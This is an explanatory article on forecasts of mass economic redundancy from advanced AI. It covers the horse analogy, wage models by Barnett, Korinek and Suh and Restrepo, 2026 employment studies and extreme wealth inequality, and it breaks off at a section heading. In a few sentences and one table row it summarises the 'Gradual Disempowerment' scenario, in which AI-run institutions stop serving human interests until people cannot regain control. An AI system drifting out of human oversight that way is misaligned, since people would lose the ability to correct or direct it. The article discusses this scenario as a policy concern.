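# If advanced AI makes most people economically redundant: forecasts of violence, quiet decline and peaceful abundance

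## What economic redundancy means and the endings people forecast

People are economically redundant when their labour no longer earns enough to live on because machines do the same work more cheaply. No country has a largely redundant population today, but a fair number of economists, AI researchers and political writers expect advanced AI to make most people redundant. They disagree about what would follow. Some foresee a rich and peaceful society, some foresee a long decline into neglect, and some fear that whoever controls the machines would get rid of everyone else.

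People become economically redundant when they can't find any employer who will pay a living wage for human work, and that doesn't change. This differs from unemployment in a recession, when people lose work because spending has dropped and employers take them back when it recovers. The British economist John Maynard Keynes already distinguished that kind of unemployment from the technological kind in 1930, as Skidelsky notes in *Labour’s Paradise Lost* (2012). Redundancy also differs from losing one particular job to a machine. In the late 1940s, American telephone companies needed several thousand switchboard operators to handle a million long-distance calls. By the time Leontief wrote *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), they needed a few dozen. An operator who lost her job could still look for another employer who needed a person and would pay a living wage.

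Some people might still find paid work in such a world, but redundancy depends on how wages compare with the cost of staying alive. It can happen because wages fall, or because the owners of machines bid up the price of the land and energy that people need.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at least as well as people. For physical work, the forecasts also assume robots. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel define capital as everything productive besides labour, including the chair and scissors in a barber's shop. The labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work, as opposed to income from owning capital. In rich countries it has historically been 60 to 80 per cent, with the rest going to capital. Trammell and Patel expect capital's share to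 approach 100 per cent once production no longer needs people anywhere.

A tiny labour share does not necessarily mean that workers are redundant. If national income grows twentyfold while the labour share drops from 60 per cent to 6, total pay still doubles. In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht (2026) rightly complains that popular argument treats a falling labour share and falling demand for labour as the same thing.

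### What work has given people besides wages

Workers would most visibly lose their wages, but that may not be their most important loss. Governments get most of their revenue from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy, so they have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed. Workers can halt production by striking together, which gives trade unions bargaining power. States have also needed ordinary people to defend the country and to enforce their rule at home. A government that wants to break up a protest has to find soldiers and police willing to do it, and keep them loyal even though they often come from the same towns as the protesters.

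The philosopher Aksel Braanen Sterri thinks that powers of this kind won ordinary people their political rights and the welfare state, helped by political elites' fear of revolution, which the Russian Revolution of 1917 strengthened. In *AI and the Transition Paradox*, Sterri concludes that the more workers AI replaces, the less power they have to demand the arrangements that would support them without work.

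He contrasts this with the view of the psychologist Steven Pinker that social spending follows from growth because people in richer countries want more education, health care and insurance, and democracies provide them. The historical figures fit both views. Nearly every country in them grew rich on its own people's labour, so they cannot show what a rich government would do if it did not need that labour.

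The journalist Leighton Woodhouse writes in *The Slow Way* that lords and slaveholders exploited people ruthlessly but had to feed them and let them raise children, because they needed their labor. Woodhouse considers economic redundancy new in history because it removes this minimal protection.

### From Keynes to the essays of 2025 and 2026

The worry is much older than AI. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) called it "technological unemployment", meaning that people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He considered this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that within a century, if there were no important wars and no important growth in population, living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times higher and the difficulty would be what to do with the leisure. He said little about how people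 would keep a claim to the income once their work mattered less, beyond hoping that "we" would spread the remaining work widely.

Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, addressed that gap in a 1982 essay. He imagined humanity back in Eden, with every good provided and nobody employed. Without new policies on income, he wrote, "everyone would starve in Paradise." Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) reprints the passage and checks his forecast against what came after. Leontief expected unemployment to ratchet upward from one business cycle to the next. American unemployment was above 10 per cent when the essay appeared, but it then fell, and several times since it has been at 5.5 per cent or lower. His forecast of joblessness failed over those decades, but inequality grew, so his question about who would get the benefit remained relevant.

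Peter Frase, an editor at the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, describes four possible outcomes in *Four Futures*, a 2012 article that grew into a 2016 book of the same name. He assumes that machines replace labour, then sorts the outcomes by whether resources are abundant or scarce and whether society is equal or hierarchical. He calls abundance with equality communism, and scarcity with equality socialism. Abundance under a hierarchy is "rentism", in which owners live by charging others to use what they own. Scarcity under a hierarchy is "exterminism", in which a rich minority that no longer needs workers confines or kills the rest.

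Recent writing differs mainly in treating AGI as something that may be close. Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay is about inequality. It argues that if property survives, nearly everything ends up with the heirs of those who were richest at the changeover and saved most. Two other works from 2025, *The Intelligence Curse* and *Gradual Disempowerment*, are more about power. Woodhouse, who interviewed two of the second work's authors, summarises both. *The Intelligence Curse* likens an AI economy to an oil state, where national income doesn't depend on most people's work and most people have few political rights. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes institutions that come to run on AI and stop serving human interests, without anyone having seized them. Albrecht's May 2026 essay challenges the premise by criticising an old comparison of Leontief's.

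### Workers and horses

Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people's role in production would shrink, as the role of horses in farming shrank until tractors had replaced them all. Horses are the one large working population that machines have made redundant.

For most of the nineteenth century, new technology did not put horses out of work. Railways replaced the stagecoach and the telegraph replaced the Pony Express, but the number of horses and mules in the United States still rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to the MIT economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, they remark that an observer in the early 1900s could have cited this record as proof that horses would always find work.

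The internal combustion engine then replaced horses, starting with those off the farm, whose number fell from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and draft animals fell below 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Tractors supplied 11 per cent of farm horsepower in 1920, about 65 per cent in 1940 and 97 per cent in 1960.

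It was hard to see that tractors were replacing horses while it was happening. In 1940, about four-fifths of farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules, and used them for different jobs. Rising output per worker is also no evidence that workers are safe from replacement. Leontief noticed that if you divide the harvest by the number of horses left, the "productivity" of horses rises every year, right up to the end.

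Leontief pointed out that farmers could not have put off replacing horses with tractors by feeding the horses fewer oats, the equivalent of a pay cut, because a horse has to eat. A mature farm horse needed about three acres of crops a year. Feed for American horses and mules took up 93 million acres of cropland in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960, and farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2007), of a history by the economist Gregory Clark, sums up the general rule by saying that the value of horses' labour "dropped below the cost of their food". Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) asks what would happen to people without property if their labour also became worth less than their food.

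In 1940, the number of horses and mules slaughtered for animal food at federally inspected plants was only 6 per cent of the number that disappeared from farms, so farmers were presumably mostly letting old animals die without breeding replacements. By 1956 the figure was 49 per cent, and most of the meat went to dogs and cats, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture (Csorba 1959). The number of animals later recovered somewhat. Olmstead and Rhode cite a count of 5.3 million in 1999, almost all kept for recreation.

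People differ from horses in ways that ought to matter a great deal. Albrecht stresses that horses had basically one job, whereas people can move into work that nobody has thought of yet. Brynjolfsson and McAfee put more weight on three other differences: people can own property, vote and revolt. People own all private capital and could spread it around, as Alaska does with part of its oil money (each eligible resident got $1,884 in 2014).

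They also write that Leontief missed such differences, which is a little unfair. He wrote in 1979 that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and, in a democracy, vote. *Jobs threatened by machines* (2016) quotes his joke that if horses had had a vote and a party, they might have got "the necessary appropriation from Congress".

Still, all three are weaker than they sound. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned next to nothing. Votes matter only while those in power respect the result, and Sterri doubts they would keep doing so once ordinary people had no other power. Whether a revolt succeeds depends on what the soldiers do. The horse comparison is therefore good evidence that a long rise in demand for a kind of labour can end. But it is poor evidence about what happens to the labourers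 afterwards, because that is a matter of politics for people, whereas owners decided what happened to their horses.

### Six endings and the questions that separate them

The forecasts come down to six main endings. Three questions account for most of the differences between them.

| Ending | Who receives the output? | Who controls armed force? | Do land and energy stay scarce? |
|---|---|---|---|
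| Unequal peace: a few own nearly everything, but the law holds and the rest get by | Owners, with something left over for others | States that still protect everyone | Perhaps, but people can afford the basics |
| Shared comfort: everyone lives well without needing a job | Everyone, through taxes or shared ownership | Governments that answer to voters | Little, or the public shares them out |
| Neglect: governments and firms stop spending on people who bring in no revenue | Owners and officials | Governments that no longer depend on citizens | Enough that each person's upkeep is a cost |
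| Gradual loss of influence: AI takes over decisions step by step until people cannot take them back | People at first, then institutions that run on AI | Those same institutions | More and more, as machine industry grows |
| Revolt: people who have lost their livelihoods rise up | Owners, which is the grievance | Soldiers and police who might change sides | At least for the time being |
| Killing or war: those with the weapons clear others away, or armed powers fight over resources | The winners | An elite or rival states, with forces that obey | Usually yes |

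Leontief used a prosperous Iowa farm family to show why it matters who receives the output. In the 1930s the family worked 75 or 80 hours a week. Fifty years later it worked far less, and its labour at the going rate was worth perhaps no more than before, but it lived much better because it owned the machines. The effect of tractors depended on whether a family owned one, however, and Conversable Economist replies that something like 90 per cent of the neighbours had left farming altogether in the meantime.

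Frase's grid has no separate place for armed force. His "hierarchy" covers both owning things and commanding people, but a billionaire in a law-abiding country has a great deal of property and no army. Unequal peace requires that separation, since somebody has to protect the small shareholder from the large one. The same poverty and anger can also lead to either revolt or killing from above, depending on who controls armed force. A revolt has some chance if the government needs human soldiers to fire on a crowd, but a much smaller one if machines will do it.

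The forecasters disagree most about scarcity. The essayist Tomas Pueyo attributes most scarcity to limits on labour, land, energy and raw materials. In *When AI Takes Our Jobs*, he expects AI to replace the labour and then make the other three so cheap that nobody needs to fight over them. Woodhouse expects an AI economy to need enormous resources for chips, data centres and robot factories, so people would compete with machines for the same land and power. Pueyo could be right about the distant future but wrong about the decades that matter, because a data centre is much quicker to build than a fusion industry. But scarcity alone does not lead to killing, since resources are as short in Frase's socialism as in his exterminism, and people under socialism ration them.

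These endings can also follow one another. Pueyo himself thinks collapse may come before abundance, through a sequence of layoffs, angry voters, higher taxes, the flight of firms and taxpayers, public debt, inflation and default. He cites 1848 as a precedent, when revolts spread from France across much of Europe. Neglect could also lead to revolt, and a government that crushed the revolt might leave the survivors to decline quietly. Or decline could come first, leaving people with too little influence to resist if somebody later decided to take their land. American horses followed a similar pattern. Their numbers fell by 44 per cent between 1920 and 1940, before the slaughterhouses' share of the yearly decline rose eightfold. A calm first decade after mass automation would therefore be weak evidence that the next decade would be calm.

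## Whether human labour will lose its market value

All six endings assume that most people's work will stop earning them a living. For that to happen, machines would have to be able to do every job and also be so cheap and plentiful that no employer would pay a person a living wage instead. Economists who take AGI seriously disagree about whether this would happen. Some think wages could fall below the cost of food, while others think workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI.

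### How machine labour could push wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, gives the most direct argument for the premise. He begins with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for how labour and capital combine to make output. Its simplest form is:

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

Y is output, A is the level of technology, K is capital and L is labour. The exponent a lies between 0 and 1 and equals capital's share of income. In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, which gives the wage:

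w = (1−a) A (K/L)^a

In Barnett's model, wages depend on how much capital there is per worker. Barnett counts AGI systems as labour because, by definition, they can replace a person in any job. Capital (K) covers only the factories, roads and other equipment that people and machines work with. Running more AGI systems therefore affects wages in the same way as adding a huge number of new workers.

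If a is 0.35, roughly capital's historical share in rich countries, and AI multiplies the effective workforce by 1,000 while capital stays the same, K/L falls to a thousandth of its original level. Wages fall to about one eleventh, because 1,000 to the power 0.35 is about 11, so somebody who earned $55,000 a year now earns about $5,000. Total output rises 89-fold. People supply only a thousandth of the labour, so their wages come to less than a tenth of one per cent of national income. For wages to recover fully, capital would also have to grow 1,000-fold, or A about 11-fold.

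Capital might well fall behind computing power for a while. Barnett points out that the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge job. But AGI would also help to build things and do research, and an 11-fold improvement in technology doesn't seem absurd for an economy with that many extra researchers. He finds it plausible that wages would rise for many years after AGI arrives.

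His long-run argument is about land and energy, which nobody can multiply by investing more. Suppose we add land to the formula with an exponent of 0.1, and let labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold. The wage falls by half, though doubling A would restore it. But rents rise about 500-fold, so a day's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. Better technology in general does not fix this, because in the formula it raises wages and rents by the same proportion. People would need ways of growing food on far less land.

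If all workers are human, starvation puts a floor under wages, because pay below subsistence shrinks the workforce until pay recovers. Barnett argues that AGI removes this floor, because machines could keep working for less than a person needs to buy food.

Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance that wages will crash below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The longer forecast looks too confident for the argument behind it. He argues that technology can't overcome scarcity forever, because productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is a good reason to expect limits eventually, but they needn't arrive by 2125. He stresses that he is forecasting wages and not starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

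### Wages that rise before they collapse

Barnett's formula describes an economy that already has AGI. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the years in which machines take over one task after another. They break all work into small tasks and rank these by how much computing power a machine needs for each. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a threshold, which rises as AI improves.

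The economy needs all kinds of tasks done together, so when machines do more of the easy ones, the remaining human tasks become more valuable and wages rise. But automation also squeezes people into fewer tasks. If those tasks can't absorb everyone, some people have to go back to work that machines also do, and from then on no worker earns more than a machine would cost for the same work. This can happen even while there are still jobs that only people can do. It depends on whether further automation pulls wages down faster than new capital raises them.

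Korinek and Suh simulate four versions:

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, without ever finishing | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before the last tasks go |
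| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take over many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard tasks remains | They collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

The 5 and 20 years match the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave for AGI in May 2023.

With the values that Korinek and Suh chose, the "collapse" takes the wage from about 1.4 units to 0.5, a fall of nearly two-thirds. That would not leave everyone destitute. Many people in rich countries could lose two-thirds of their pay and still eat, but they would be poor, even though the economy would be growing by 18 per cent a year. In this model, 0.5 is also what people would earn if they had no capital to work with, so AGI wipes out everything that tools and machines had added to a worker's pay.

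Scarce land hurts workers here too. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about 10 years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after about 25 years a worker earns no more than a machine. But if AI also speeds up research, technology improves and raises wages along with everything else.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek attributes the differences between scenarios to how complex the various tasks are and how fast AI progresses. People can observe AI's progress as it happens, but nobody knows how hard the hardest human tasks are. Korinek and Suh take the AGI scenarios seriously because, they argue, the brain's computing capacity is finite, so there must be a limit to how hard human tasks can be.

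### A wage tied to the price of computing

Human labour can keep some market value because computing power costs money. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference volume, assumes that AI can do any work given enough compute. Compute keeps growing, but it is limited at any given time, so using it for one job leaves less for others. A worker's labour is therefore worth the compute it saves. If doing an hour of a plumber's work took $30 of compute, a plumber could earn up to $30 an hour.

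Restrepo divides work into two kinds. The economy needs more bottleneck work, such as food, energy, science and national security, to keep growing. Machines end up doing all of this work, though people may work alongside them. Supplementary work, such as the arts and hospitality, doesn't have to expand for the economy to grow. Some of it may stay entirely in human hands, but its pay can't rise above the cost of automating it, because employers would then automate it. Since compute keeps growing and the workforce does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero.

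Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages in his model never fall below their pre-AGI level. If some workers cut themselves off in a zone without AI and produced everything for one another in the old way, they would earn what they used to earn. In a competitive economy, people work where they produce most, so if they work outside the zone, their labour must be worth at least as much there.

Restrepo can be right and so can Korinek and Suh, because Restrepo's model has no factories, tools or other ordinary capital. His starting wage is what people can produce by labour alone, the same level to which wages fall in Korinek and Suh's collapse. Today's workers earn much more than that because they have so much equipment. People who wanted to leave the AI economy and live as before would need land and equipment as well as each other's labour, and those who owned neither would have to outbid AI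 firms for them. Restrepo concedes that his proof fails if other resources are scarce, but replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from labour and such resources would still rise. That rise might not help people who own nothing but their labour.

The result also concerns the total, so some workers can lose heavily even as it rises. Their losses depend partly on what limits automation. If compute is scarce, firms automate a job only when they can afford to, and workers move gradually into other tasks. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each breakthrough affects a group of workers at once. Once machines can do the last task that was left to a group, the group's pay drops suddenly to the cost of the compute that replaces it.

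Restrepo's figures suggest that compute could stay scarce for some time. He puts the capacity of all the world's computers at about 10^21 operations per second, and that of one human brain at 10^16 to 10^18. By that measure, the computers together matched 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and matching eight billion people would take roughly 16 to 23 doublings of capacity. But the figure for computers rests on a 2023 estimate, and capacity has grown since. The comparison also assumes that a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do the same job. For some jobs it needs far less, as a pocket calculator does for arithmetic.

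### Comparative advantage and the price of bread

Economists who doubt that people will run out of work usually appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose robots and people can each write reports or bake bread:

| | Reports in an hour | Loaves in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 20 |
| Person | 1 | 2 |

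Suppose a robot can bake 20 loaves or write 100 reports in an hour, while a person can bake two loaves or write one report. The robot is better at both, but it gives up five reports for every loaf it bakes, while a person gives up only half a report. If ten people switch from writing reports to baking for an hour, there are 10 fewer reports and 20 more loaves. One robot can then stop baking for an hour and write 100 reports instead, which leaves the same amount of bread as before and 90 more reports. However good robots get, a trade like this is possible as long as their time is worth something.

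Suppose an hour of robot time costs $1, and a robot bakes 20 loaves in an hour while a human baker makes two. No employer will then pay the baker more than 10 cents an hour. If flour cost nothing, a loaf would cost only the 5 cents of robot time that goes into it, so an hour's pay would buy two loaves, exactly what the baker could have made alone. Comparative advantage guarantees that trade can't leave people worse off than if they worked for themselves.

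Now suppose that the owners of robots want land for data centres, which raises the cost of the land needed to grow wheat for one loaf to $4.95 and the price of the loaf to $5. The baker still earns 10 cents an hour, so ten hours of work buys a fifth of a loaf. People still have a comparative advantage in baking and both sides still gain from the exchange, but the baker starves. Baking at home wouldn't help, because somebody without land can't grow wheat. Barnett writes more generally that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy enough calories. American farmers had made much the same calculation about the 93 million acres that once fed their horses and mules.

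Restrepo also explains why machines would take on some of all essential work, contrary to the popular belief that they would specialise in what they do best and leave whole occupations to people. If people did all the baking and machines did everything else, the machines' output would keep growing while the supply of bread stayed the same. Bread would become so valuable that firms would use machines to make it as well. Textbook examples of comparative advantage tend to involve two countries of similar size, but when one side is vastly larger, it makes both goods and sets the prices.

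### Work that people may keep

Customers may prefer some things to come from a person. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples, since a society might keep those jobs for people even if machines could do them. In their model, enough of these jobs would let wages keep growing after full automation became possible. Barnett also thinks laws might protect some human work, and he expects people to hesitate for a while before letting AGI govern or manage.

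Restrepo is more doubtful that people will insist on human workers. He asks whether you would still want a human therapist if you could have an AI system that emulates the best therapists in the world, knows you perfectly and never gets tired. Many patients probably would not, at least if the AI were cheaper. People do pay to watch other people sing, play football and preach, and better machines would not change what they are paying for. But these jobs seem unlikely to employ most of the workforce, and most of the pay goes to the famous. In Korinek and Suh's model, when workers differ in how easily machines can replace them, a shrinking group of superstars earns more and more while most workers' labour loses its market value, a loss that might not show up in the average wage.

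Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) suggest in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking what machines produce could remain human work. They expect the cost of any measurable task to fall towards the cost of the compute needed to do it. Checking the result takes human time and experience, which do not get cheaper, so they think the money will go to people who can verify AI's output and take legal responsibility for it. They warn against leaving the checking to other AI systems, which may miss the same errors.

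Somebody will surely have to answer for what AI does, but Catalini and colleagues themselves describe how this source of work could disappear. Beginners learn to judge work by doing the routine parts of it, so firms that automate those parts stop producing future experts. Today's experts also help to train their replacements by writing down what they know. Even if neither happened, checking would require expertise, and most people don't have any that an AI firm would pay for.

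### How fast employers could replace people

In November 2026, Tao Lin, a safeguards researcher at Anthropic, told the nonprofit Palisade Research that "pretty much all humans on Earth will become unemployable". He expects people to lose their current jobs, move briefly into other occupations, and then depend on the state with no hope of working again. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says Pretty Much All Humans Will Become “Permanently Unemployable”*, gives the timescale as months, though the words he quotes from Lin include no date. Wilkins also notes that Anthropic pays staff partly in shares and that the interview appeared days before the company went public.

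Lin argues that nobody will be employable once AI is more capable than any person. That conclusion does not necessarily follow, because if compute is scarce, a less capable human worker could still be cheaper than AI.

Citrini, a small equity-research firm, caused a panic in financial markets in February 2026 with a scenario in which AI ends most white-collar employment by 2028. In the scenario, layoffs cut spending, so firms lose sales and lay off more people. This spiral is a severe recession, but it doesn't in itself make anyone economically redundant. Whatever machines produce is somebody's income, so spending keeps falling only if the people who receive that income neither spend nor invest it. A government can also send people money to spend. The danger for workers is that firms might buy more compute instead of rehiring when sales recover.

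The economist Raghuram Rajan replied in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?* that Citrini was too pessimistic about how fast change would come. Firms are slow to change, and customers want reliable service, which favours established companies even if their technology is old. He notes that automatic telephone exchanges were possible in the 1920s, but the last human operator in the United States kept her job until the 1980s. The last operator is a misleading measure, though, because Leontief's figures show that the number of operators needed for a given number of long-distance calls fell by more than half in the roughly three decades after the late 1940s.

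In other ways Rajan finds Citrini not pessimistic enough. He thinks a lot depends on how hard AI companies compete. If a few of them dominate, they can charge high prices and keep most of the gains. Office workers who lose their jobs would then look for work as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants, and pay in those jobs would fall too. If AI companies compete hard, AI will be cheap, and the firms that use it can cut their prices, sell more and hire people elsewhere. He considers strong competition more likely on current trends. But if Restrepo is right that the cost of replacing workers sets the limit on their pay, cheap AI would also lower that limit.

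Surveys of firms support Rajan on speed. Between February and April 2026, the Banque de France asked some 7,000 firms about AI (Genre and Parpais, 2026). It found that 67 per cent of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, but only 31 per cent of the users had seen productivity gains so far. The most common obstacle to wider use, which 38 per cent of firms named, was that they couldn't find enough uses for it. Firms expect larger productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on jobs over the next three years.

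### Employment in 2026

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from American payrolls. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls covering over 26 million workers. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sort occupations into five groups by how many of the tasks AI could do, and compare how employment in each group changed after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

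Total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no mass displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and base pay hardly changed. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people use it to assist their own work.

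Whether AI caused the gap is disputed. When the first version of the study appeared in August 2025, economists at Google blamed interest rates (Fortune, 2026). But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or leave out technology firms. Their own summary lists several doubts that are harder to dismiss: the gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

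French researchers found a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 8 October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But employees in France are leaving their jobs less often, and firms that use AI intensively have not shrunk noticeably compared with others.

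Results from Canada and Norway are more reassuring. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, November 2026). In an earlier study for the agency, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not AI could do much of the work. They could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

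If AI use alone destroyed entry-level jobs, Norway should have been among the first places to show it, because 35 per cent of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, the highest figure in Europe, against an EU average of 15 per cent. Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) reports that researchers there compared young people in more and less exposed occupations in three different ways and found no evidence that AI made the young especially vulnerable.

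None of these studies finds anything like economic redundancy. The American data cover jobs in a fixed set of firms and don't track the people who failed to get them. Some of those people may have found decent work in less exposed occupations. That would make the gap look bigger by adding workers to the comparison group, even though those people would not be redundant. The figures are also evidence against Citrini's timetable. For most white-collar employment to end by 2028, jobs in the most exposed occupations would have to go from slow growth to collapse in about two years.

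But we can't tell from the figures whether Barnett is right about AGI, because they come from an economy in which AI still can't do everything. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly in the early years, just as they do under business as usual. The number of American horses was likewise still growing at the start of the twentieth century, before machines replaced them. We would therefore expect stable employment in 2026 whether or not a collapse is coming.

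Pay in the jobs that AI can't yet do would be more informative. People who lose office work are not redundant if they can still earn a living as plumbers, nurses or waiters. But if so many move into those jobs that pay falls below the cost of living, AI will have started to make people economically redundant.

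## Secure property, transfers and extreme inequality in a peaceful society

If wages fell below the cost of living but the law still protected property, people would have to live on what they owned or what others gave them. Such a society could be peaceful and very rich, but a few families could end up owning nearly everything. Trammell and Patel explain why this hasn't happened already and how it might.

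### Why accumulating capital has raised wages

Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or some other shock interrupts it, because rich people save a larger share of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital has needed workers. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so each hammer earns less as owners accumulate more of them. Workers, meanwhile, become more valuable because each has more equipment to use.

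How much the owners gain depends on how far the return on capital falls. Suppose an economy has $100 billion of capital, which earns 10 per cent a year, and pays $20 billion in wages. The owners then double their capital. As they add to it, the return might fall steadily to 4 per cent or to 8 per cent, or it might not fall at all:

| | Before | Return falls to 4% | Return falls to 8% | Return stays at 10% |
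|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' income | $10bn | $8bn | $16bn | $20bn |
| Wages | $20bn | $29bn | $23bn | $20bn |
| Capital's share of income | 33% | 22% | 41% | 50% |

Capital and labour are gross complements if accumulating capital lowers capital's share of income, as in the 4 per cent column, and gross substitutes if it raises that share, as in the 8 and 10 per cent columns. Wages still rise in the 8 per cent column, so workers don't necessarily lose when capital is a gross substitute for labour. In the 10 per cent column workers gain nothing, because the new machines run without them. Wages fall only if machines use scarce resources that workers also need, such as the land and factories in Barnett's model.

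There is good evidence that capital and labour have been gross complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least for the United States. Until recently, capital's share of income in rich countries showed no lasting rise, even though owners had accumulated much more capital. Growth in the richest countries has also been roughly steady for centuries, whereas if machines could already multiply without workers, every improvement in them could have permanently raised the growth rate.

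If full automation lets robots build and run other robots, they stay useful however many there are. The return on capital then stops falling as more is added, and capital owners' share of income approaches 100 per cent.

### From a Gini coefficient of 0.42 to 0.95

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the American figure at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everybody held the same mix of assets, income would be as unequal as wealth, with a Gini of 0.75.

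But people hold very different assets. Real estate, usually the family home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house does nothing to help build robots or run data centres. Company shares would probably gain much more from automation, and the wealthiest 1 per cent of Americans own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that households hold. The next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the bottom half owns 1 per cent. That implies a Gini coefficient of about 0.9 or more for shares, and ownership of private AI startups is even more unequal.

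Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that the income Gini might settle at 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return from then on. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The 0.95 is a guess, but a reasonable one given the shareholding figures.

The Gini of 0.95 also measures income before taxes and transfers. If a government taxes everyone's income at the same rate t and pays the money back in equal amounts, the Gini falls to (1 − t) times its old level. A tax of about a third would reduce it from 0.95 to 0.63, and a tax of 56 per cent would reduce it to 0.42. Some rich countries already collect more than a third of national income in tax, though mostly from wage earners. With a tax of a third, somebody who owned nothing would receive a third of the average income, which could be a very large sum by today's standards.

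### Why the highest savers pull away

Trammell and Patel expect people to save at different rates. If two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20 per cent a year, and one saves half of its income while the other saves nine-tenths, their fortunes grow by 10 and 18 per cent a year respectively. After 50 years, the thriftier family is 33 times as rich as the other, and after 100 years it is more than 1,000 times as rich. After full automation, such saving no longer lowers returns or raises other people's wages, as it would have in the past.

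Rich families also tend to earn higher returns, because they can pay for better advice and invest in private companies, which do not sell shares to the public. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Today, new entrepreneurs regularly become richer than families with inherited wealth, but if AI systems did the work of entrepreneurs, the profits would go to the owners of those systems. In Trammell and Patel's forecast, as Patel summarises it, the descendants of the "most patient and sophisticated" of today's AI investors end up controlling all the galaxies.

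Heirs do squander fortunes, and this has limited how long they last. But at high rates of return, staying thrifty for centuries would take little self-denial. A family with $100 billion that earned 20 per cent a year would have to spend $20 billion every year just to stop its fortune from growing. The assumption about returns is weaker, because Trammell and Patel admit that AI could help small savers by making it easier to value private companies or to pool people's money. Differences in saving would still widen the gap between fortunes, though more slowly.

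This kind of inequality does not by itself make anyone poorer. In the example, even the less thrifty family is 117 times richer after 50 years than at the start. The people in danger are those who own nothing when wages disappear, because they have nothing to reinvest.

### Countries that stop catching up

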